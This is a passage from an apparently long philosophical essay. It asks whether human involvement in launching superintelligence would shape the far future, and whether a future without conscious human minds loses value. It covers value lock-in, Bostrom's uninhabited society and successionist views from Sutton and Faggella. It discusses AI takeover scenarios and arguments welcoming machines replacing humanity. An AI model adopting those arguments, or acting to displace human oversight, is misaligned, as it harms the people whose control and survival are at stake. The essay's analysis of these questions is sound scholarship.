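Now suppose the rule has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the first century, but the risk of losing it then halves every century, to 25 per cent, 12.5 per cent and so on. Its chance of lasting for ever is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29.

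Nearly all the danger comes early. The chance is already down to 30 per cent after five centuries and hardly falls after that.

The risk has to fall fast enough, though. If it were a half in the first century, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries would be 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero.

| Time | 1% risk every century | 50% risk, halving every century | Risk of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on |
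|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 years | 90% | 29% | 9% |
| 10,000 years | 37% | 29% | 1% |
| 1 million years | almost zero | 29% | 0.01% |

A real risk probably wouldn't keep halving forever, since there might always be aliens or some unknown physical event. But if the risk stopped falling at one in a million per century, a rule that had survived its early dangers would still last another 100 million years on average.

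MacAskill gives a reason to expect the risk to fall, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for 10 years can use them to make itself secure for the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each stage. It would have a 17 per cent chance of surviving 17 stages, which would cover about 1.3 million years. If it faced a 10 per cent risk every decade instead, it would have a 17 per cent chance of lasting 170 years.

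These numbers are invented, but the comparison shows why a group in power doesn't need perfect technology at the start, as long as it can reduce the threats to its position faster than new ones appear. This is a problem for the launch argument, because the people who wrote the rule can't keep renewing it once they have dropped out. Somebody else with power, probably a machine, has to want to renew it.

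### How competition could erase the starting point

Hanson doubts that values will become fixed so easily. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias response to *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change their values a great deal. Software also changes and decays, even though it doesn't age. An immortal mind's values might therefore change too. He also thinks that one power is unlikely to take over the world unless some AI improves extremely suddenly, which he doesn't expect. Even a power that did would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

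Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) treats as contentious the claims that society is malleable now, that people can shape future values, and that societies tend to be malleable early in history and rigid later.

The methods that Finnveden and colleagues describe answer part of Hanson's objection. Unlike a firm run by people, an institution run by AI could return its staff to the state they were in on the day it opened, or ask its dead founder to settle a dispute. But Finnveden and colleagues assume a dominant power, or an agreement among most of the world's powers to create one. Without that, whichever values spread best might prevail. The hybrid and automated civilisations could then end up with the same values even if they started with different ones.

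Competition wouldn't necessarily erase all early human influence. An AI whose goal is to fill a galaxy with gardens may be just as good at winning it as one whose goal is to fill it with libraries, and Finnveden and colleagues expect values to constrain what AI systems do much less than they constrain people. A goal for how to use the galaxy could therefore survive a long contest. The rule about refusing work would be in more danger, because a rival whose machines never refuse would get more done every day. Without a dominant power, the features most likely to last are those that don't slow anyone down, and human involvement in decisions usually does.

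An obvious remedy is to restrain the competition. MacAskill would like humanity to spend a long time, perhaps centuries, reflecting on what is good before doing anything irreversible, and he suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a body strong enough to enforce this would be the most likely to freeze values, possibly the wrong ones. He has a point, because such a body would have much of the power needed by the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

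### How agreement could erase it

The starting point would also stop mattering if all sufficiently intelligent minds eventually agreed about what is good. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss this possibility in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that, under the right conditions, even a world dictator would work out what was truly valuable and pursue it.

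This view has some support, since people with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and most societies have come to condemn slavery. Many moral disputes are really disputes about facts, which superintelligent advisers could help settle.

Even so, Moorhouse and MacAskill are doubtful. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about it is weak evidence of what people ultimately want. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying people's preferences can both support a new hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to turn everyone's life into uniform bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, and the second might be horrified.

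People also agree partly because disagreeing would harm their interests. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People also haven't reflected on their values for very long. Their values may move further apart with more reflection, just as two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but may not be after each walks 100 miles.

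Uploading could make people more different from one another. Some might stay much as they are, while others might upload themselves and change into many different forms. The collaborative route might therefore make the far future more sensitive to early choices and make the effects of those choices harder to predict.

Finnveden and colleagues concede that institutions which think freely about ethics might all reach similar conclusions. If so, only those that refused to think about certain questions could preserve very different values. The way a civilisation was launched would then have less influence on it if it kept an open mind, and a great deal if it closed its mind early.

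Goertzel expects a superintelligent AI to outgrow its first goals, which would mainly guide its early development. He would rather build AI systems that are cooperative by nature, and he expects human values to develop into post-human ones roughly as cavemen's values developed into ours. The people who launch an AI might then pass on a general character instead of a specific goal. But modern people have discarded many of cavemen's values, and Goertzel doesn't explain why cooperativeness would be more likely to last than a goal.

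### What integration adds

The second premise requires the two routes to lead to different launches. Both civilisations train their AI on human writing, and people in both test and correct the systems before letting them run alone. Human influence is therefore already present throughout the automated civilisation's machines when its engineers step back. Integration can matter in the long run only if it adds something to that influence.

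In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, propose that people take part in improving AI. They call this "co-improvement" and contrast it with self-improvement, in which people build a system that then improves itself. They want developers to train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing failures, and to measure how well it does so. People and AI would also develop safety methods and the AI's values together, and the people would become better researchers as the AI improved.

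They expect co-improvement to be faster and safer than self-improvement, and to let people steer at every step. But they accept that AI will eventually far surpass humans on every measure, and that successful co-improvement should end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. So their proposal is largely about the early stage of AI development. They also hope that humans will always be a "necessary" part of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with AI far surpassing them unless people choose to keep themselves necessary.

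Weston and Foerster give some support for the claim that training AI to collaborate would make it a better collaborator, since AI became better at writing code when developers concentrated on that. They give no experimental evidence that working with people is faster than automating the research, and it could be faster only while people still improve the result. Speed may also conflict with safety. If co-improvement brought superintelligence five years sooner, people would have five fewer years to decide what they wanted from it.

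They distinguish their idea from scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI on work that people can't easily judge alone. An overseer approves or rejects what the AI has done, while a research partner helps choose the question, so she can object before anyone has spent a year on the wrong one. She may also understand the system well enough to know what to object to. In the example, an overseer who checked the AI against a list of known dangers would never add the rule about refusing work if it wasn't on the list, but a partner who had spent months designing new minds might think of it.

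A person might also think of a concern without being the AI's partner, and the AI could ask people what worried them. Integration makes the biggest difference on questions that nobody has written about, where the training data give little guidance and the overseers don't yet know what to look for. Copied and merged minds may raise many such questions, but there is no evidence yet on how often a human partner would answer them differently from a well-trained AI with human overseers.

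### Uploads or enhanced humans first

A more demanding proposal is to create uploads or greatly enhanced humans first, and let them build any later superintelligence. The process would then start with a human mind, not just a record of what humans have said. Finnveden and colleagues agree that an upload would carry over human goals in great detail.

But they see two problems. First, people's goals are often about themselves. If a woman wants to be happy and is copied a thousand times, each copy wants her own happiness, and the copies may fight over it. Second, human values change with age, hunger and social pressure, so a newly designed AI might eventually preserve its makers' values better than an upload of one of them would.

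The order is also hard to arrange. Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AI to come before uploads, so everyone capable of building it would have to wait. Even if enhanced humans came first, they might go on to build AI. In a 1996 essay that Goertzel quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined enhanced people finding better ways to enhance people, and their even cleverer successors either doing the same or building AI that ran at computer speeds. If they built the AI, de Garis's doublings would begin a generation later, though the people launching it would be wiser if enhancement had improved their wisdom as well as their intelligence.

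### Gradual symbiosis and the growth curve

Tim Tyler objected to the idea that machines will reach human level and then suddenly take off. In his view, people and machines have designed computers together for decades, and ordinary automation is gradually shrinking the human part. He thought this process produces a different growth curve from a sudden take-off.

Suppose designing a better AI takes 100 tasks, each of which takes a person a week, and machines are 100 times faster at any task they have mastered. The design takes 100 weeks if people do everything, about 50 if machines do half the tasks, 11 if they do 90, two if they do 99, and one if they do them all. In the sudden version, the time falls from 100 weeks to one in a single step. In Tyler's version, people are still doing part of the work when the time halves and then falls to 11 weeks, so they have time to notice problems and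 change course, though handing over the last task still doubles the speed.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding supports a similar view with an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel used its own chips to help design better ones, so it was already a self-improving system of people and machines, but its growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding adds that even if a million times as many agents were suddenly writing better software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. Naam was writing in 2010, when Intel's machines ran simulations and its engineers decided what to build, so we can learn little from his example about what happens once machines make those decisions too. Still, agents' growing share of the work at AI companies looks more like Tyler's gradual change than a single leap.

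If Tyler is right, the launch of superintelligence may be spread over years and involve thousands of people. People would then have more chances to influence it, but later developers would also have more chances to undo what earlier ones did. A gradual launch would also weaken the case for deliberately choosing the collaborative route, because ordinary automation would keep people involved for a while on either route.

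### Whether the change would be for the better

The best reason to think human influence at the start would last is that people can refuse to take part. Someone who wanted to use the first superintelligence to seize power would find it harder if running the system took thousands of people, because some of them might object and stop working. If loyal AI did all the work, no person would be in a position to refuse. People in the system might also notice a cruelty that nobody had told the machines to avoid.

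But people bring their rivalries with them. Members of two hostile governments, each thinking alongside its own AI, might both rush the launch because they feared each other more than they feared making a mistake. The people who win power may not be typical either. MacAskill thinks that likely dictators are more sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic than the average person, and more likely to do something like torture their enemies for entertainment. The collaborative route could give such a person the means to live forever and to fill the government with copies of himself.

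The technology might also change people before they make the important choices. Under social pressure, members of a political movement might give themselves an unshakeable loyalty to it and then be unable to want that loyalty removed. If they helped to launch a superintelligence, the values that lasted would be human in origin, but few people outside the movement would have chosen them.

A lot therefore depends on who is integrated. Ten thousand people from many countries, who could leave the system and whose work it needed, would be some protection against a bad launch, but five uploads of one man would be a danger. Weston and Foerster hope that groups of people and AI systems can combine different viewpoints and reach a consensus, but training an AI to collaborate doesn't determine whom it collaborates with.

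To combine the three premises, suppose the feature has the 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever from the earlier calculation, and that integration changes it in one case out of ten, for the better 60 per cent of the time. The collaborative route then permanently improves the future in about 1.7 per cent of cases and permanently worsens it in about 1.2 per cent. If the gains and losses are equally large, the net effect is equivalent to about a 0.6 per cent chance of a permanent improvement, which could outweigh everything the route does for people now alive if the future is big enough. But if the losses are one and a half times as large as the gains, the expected benefit is zero.

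## Whether the far future is worth less without human minds in it

Lasting influence is only worth having if some futures are better than others, and two futures can differ in value even when the same things happen in both. Suppose that in the year 12000 the hybrid and automated civilisations each perform the same new symphony, and both audiences applaud and write to tell the composer how moved they were. The hybrid audience enjoys the music, while the automated audience processes the sound and responds the same way without feeling anything, just as a thermometer registers heat without feeling hot.

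Philosophers use the term "phenomenal consciousness" for the felt side of experience, such as the pain of a burn. If a thing can be good only by being good for someone who feels, then even a perfect concert would have no value in an automated civilisation that lacked phenomenal consciousness.

There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that if we are lucky, consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. If we are unlucky, only a few of the useful kinds of information processing involve it. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which existing AIs lack. That is weak evidence against machine consciousness, since brain waves may only reflect how neurons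 happen to work.

### A society with nobody in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how competition could turn a civilisation of human minds into one that feels nothing. In this scenario, which he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", people first upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers then learn to separate a mind into modules for different abilities and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, which puts pressure on everyone to adopt the standard.

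An uploaded human mind working as an accountant might stop doing arithmetic because she can rent a better arithmetic module. She might then hire a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans her goals and makes her personal decisions. Each change would make her more productive, so a colleague who insisted on doing his own sums would gradually lose his clients to her.

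People can afford such hobbies today because, as Bostrom points out, the economy has long grown faster than the population. Uploads could double their numbers in days. Without limits on copying, average income would fall close to subsistence, and the colleague could no longer afford to work inefficiently.

Consciousness plays no part in these steps. The accountant's clients pay for accurate accounts, whether or not whatever prepares them is conscious. Bostrom brings in consciousness only when he asks what the surviving structures would be worth. Some might be much simpler than a human mind, like a single arithmetic module, and others much more complex, like a vast colony of modules. He compares the simple ones to a piece of brain that a surgeon removes to stop epileptic seizures, since nobody thinks the surgeon harms that piece. He compares the complex ones to corporations, which most people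 assume feel no pain or pleasure beyond what their members feel. If these comparisons hold, the society could be richer and cleverer than any before it but contain no conscious beings, which is what Bostrom means by "uninhabited".

Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their welfare matters. He also doesn't claim the scenario will happen. Modules for mathematics, language and decisions might work well only when tailored to one another, in which case the most efficient unit could still be about as complex as a human mind. Even if companies aren't conscious, a colony might be if its modules exchange information far faster than a company's employees do.

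A conscious society could also go badly. In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers can feel, but spend all their time improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can sustain, because uploads can reproduce without attracting mates, and an auditor could verify their qualities more efficiently by inspecting them directly.

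His remedy is to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that are conscious and enjoy things for their own sake. Any country that did this alone would fall behind the rest, so he thinks the policy would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. He accepts that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### The case for successors

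Some writers think people should be glad to give way to machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent robots as humanity's children, who would inherit our culture instead of our genes. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy when their children outdo and outlive them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton uses the same comparison. *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, on Slashdot, quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, and saying that he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA".

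In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argues that succession is inevitable. He reasons that no organisation can decide for humanity how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He says the successors could be AIs or humans augmented by AI, so his argument applies to both the automated and the hybrid civilisation and gives no reason to prefer either.

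Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a great success in that effort. It would also begin a new stage in the universe. Parents can produce intelligent children without understanding intelligence, but designers who understand it can change it deliberately, and the minds they design can design others. He ranks this stage with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. He says we can choose whether to see these minds as our offspring or be horrified by them.

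Patel replies that the Nazis were human too, and that people would be alarmed at handing power to a future generation of Nazis. So even if we count AIs as family, we still have to ask what they would do. He would give them sound values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents try to do for their children. Sutton is unsure that any values are universal, but agrees that change should be voluntary.

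In *The future of AI*, a talk given in February, Sutton (2026) says that if AI is the universe's inevitable next big step, we should embrace it with courage and pride. But inevitability alone is no reason for pride. The sun will inevitably burn out, and that doesn't give us a reason to be proud. A designed mind could also be extremely intelligent without feeling anything, so the step Sutton welcomes might lead to Bostrom's uninhabited society.

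Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, avoids this problem by making consciousness central. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, by the journalist Sigal Samuel, describes a symposium Faggella organised in New York in September 2025 on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be its best carrier. This implies that a worthy successor must be conscious, and that it must also spread consciousness further than people could and develop kinds of value they can't imagine. The title of his interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, states the first requirement.

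The criteria are only useful if somebody can check them, and an AI trained on human writing could describe joy and grief perfectly whether or not it felt either. Faggella's torch comparison also gives people a better reason to create a successor than to end humanity. To justify human extinction, he would need to show that people were using resources that the successor could use for something much better.

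### Loyalty to humanity

At Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people.

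Alexander can imagine agreeing with either man. In his optimistic story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly. They have political squabbles and monuments, and they make beautiful art that we would understand no better than a caveman would understand James Joyce's *Ulysses*. In his pessimistic story, a machine that feels nothing kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He would want successors to be conscious, distinct individuals who care about things like art and philosophy.

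He doesn't expect merging with AI to guarantee any of this. People haven't merged with swords, guns or laptops, even though surgeons could implant a gun in someone's arm. Like Bostrom, he thinks a real merger would mean rebuilding most of the brain, and he expects AI alone to be ahead by the time that is possible.

Even if the machines met all his conditions, Alexander would still be bothered by AI replacing humans by force. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. If scientists found a clever way to defeat them, he thinks even Page would want to use it. He adds that it would not have been racist for a Native American to oppose being wiped out by English colonists. He bases his objection on the basic rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing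 to accept replacement by AI if it happened without force.

This is a strong objection to killing people, but it doesn't show that the future would be worth less afterwards. A thief may spend stolen money better than its owner would have. The objection also doesn't apply if people die out because they freely stop having children, which Alexander's optimistic story allows.

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel makes a stronger claim in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He treats it as a moral axiom that the future's worth depends on whether we can recognise it as human, because we become less able to judge civilisations as they move further away from people like us. That is a good reason for caution, but a civilisation we can't judge may still have value, just as *Ulysses* has value even though a caveman couldn't understand it.

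Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, say that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational. A machine might have all three qualities, so they can't easily justify preferring humans to every possible successor. Lavazza and Vilaça themselves suggest that a successor could preserve humanity's value and pass it on if humans faced extinction.

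People may also want more than survival. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a later essay in which Alexander says that, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned with them, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and how most of humanity would have consented to it. She thinks people could live in comfort for millions of years and still have lost something important.

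### Four cases

The value that a human part adds depends heavily on what the machines feel. Let s be the share of a civilisation's thinking that human minds do, and let m be the value of a unit of machine thinking compared with a unit of human thinking. This is crude, because an hour of grief and an hour of joy may involve the same amount of thinking. But it gives the average value of a unit of thinking as

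s + m(1 − s) with a human part, and m without one.

The human part therefore adds s(1 − m). The table shows the results as a fraction of what the civilisation would be worth if all its thinking were as valuable as human thinking.

| Machines | Human share | Value with the human part | Value without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious, with lives as good as ours | any | all | all |
| Feel nothing | one half | one half | none |
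| Feel nothing | one thousandth | one thousandth | none |
| Feel nothing | one quadrillionth | one quadrillionth | none |

If the machines are conscious and the human part is gone, the future could still be as good as any other. People may have suffered terribly during the transition, but someone who cares equally about all minds has no further reason to regret that later minds aren't human.

If the machines are conscious, a remaining human part adds variety and keeps something many people love, but very little of the total value depends on it. Conscious machines might also suffer, in which case m would be negative, the future could be worse than an empty one, and a tiny human part would hardly make up for it.

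If the machines feel nothing and the human part is gone, the result is Bostrom's uninhabited society. But Mogensen argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it. The society might then contain beings it would be wrong to mistreat. That doesn't obviously make it good to fill a galaxy with them, since existing wouldn't benefit them.

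If the machines feel nothing and a human part remains, every experience in the civilisation belongs to the human part. Integration matters most to value in this case, but a shrinking human part preserves less and less of the value the civilisation could have had. Bostrom makes a similar point about conscious minds that survive as an ever-smaller fraction of the population. He calls this a disaster even if their numbers never fall, because the rest of the population uses up resources that could have supported more lives worth living.

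The number of people still matters, though. Eight billion people living well for 10,000 years would have 80 trillion years of good life between them, even if they did only a quadrillionth of the thinking. Only someone who thinks it is important to create more happy people would see that outcome as a disaster. Bostrom also allows that unfeeling robots could be a benefit if they created so much wealth that conscious minds had more in total, despite having a smaller share.

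How the human share of the thinking shrinks also matters. If a woman's brain stays whole while a vast machine grows around it, she can still enjoy a symphony. If she instead replaces her abilities one by one, like the accountant, the human part may end up as a fragment that approves transactions and feels nothing. The human part might do a quadrillionth of the system's thinking in either case, but only the whole brain would preserve any experience.

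Uploads would help only if they were conscious. If consciousness depends on how a brain organises information, an upload might be conscious even if a newly designed AI wasn't. If it depends on living tissue, neither would be conscious, and only beings with biological brains could experience the future.

### What could matter without a human part

A human origin adds little by itself. People built the first machines in both civilisations, and they would also have built the paperclip machine.

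A continuous line of descent seems more important to many people. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), another essay by Torres, distinguishes two groups who accept that posthumans should replace our biological species. One wants the posthumans to be transformed versions of us, and the other would let newly built AIs displace us. Torres opposes both and thinks biological humans would soon die out in either case.

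Descent doesn't ensure that the future will have value, since Bostrom's outsourcers descend from humans in an unbroken line. But it may give us a reason to prefer a future that belongs to our descendants. A father can care more about his own daughter than about a stranger's without thinking her life is worth more. Similarly, people might want their own descendants to settle the galaxy while accepting that conscious strangers could make equally good use of it. This kind of loyalty needn't depend on biology, since parents also feel it toward adopted children.

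Shared values might matter more than descent. Suppose the automated civilisation's machines look after gardens and perform symphonies because people once loved them. If the machines are conscious, they may enjoy these things as we do. If they aren't, the value of what they do depends on whether beauty matters when nobody experiences it, which philosophers have long disputed. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. Someone who agrees with him can find some value in a symphony that nobody hears, but many people will find none.

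Human descendants might not keep our values either. An essay in Forethought's newsletter points out that values will probably shift dramatically over long periods even without AI. It proposes a compromise in which current values govern the space around us, while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible.

A machine that felt nothing could still act on the human belief that experience matters. If its makers had given it that value, it might fill the galaxy with minds that could feel, even with no human part left in it. But it would have to know which minds could feel, and it couldn't use its own experience to find out, because it would have none.
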